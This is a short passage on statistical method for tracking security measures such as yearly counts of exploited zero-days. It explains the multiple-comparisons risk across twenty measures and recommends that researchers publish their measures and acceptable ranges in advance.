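Under the null hypothesis, every measure should stay within its earlier range. For example, 150 exploited zero-days in one year would be outside the recent range of 60 to 100, though researchers would still have to rule out better detection by defenders as the cause. Measures can also leave their ranges by chance. If 20 independent measures each have a 5 per cent chance of doing so in a year when nothing has changed, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. Before they see the figures for 2026, researchers should therefore publish their measures, the ranges and the number of exceptions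 they would accept.
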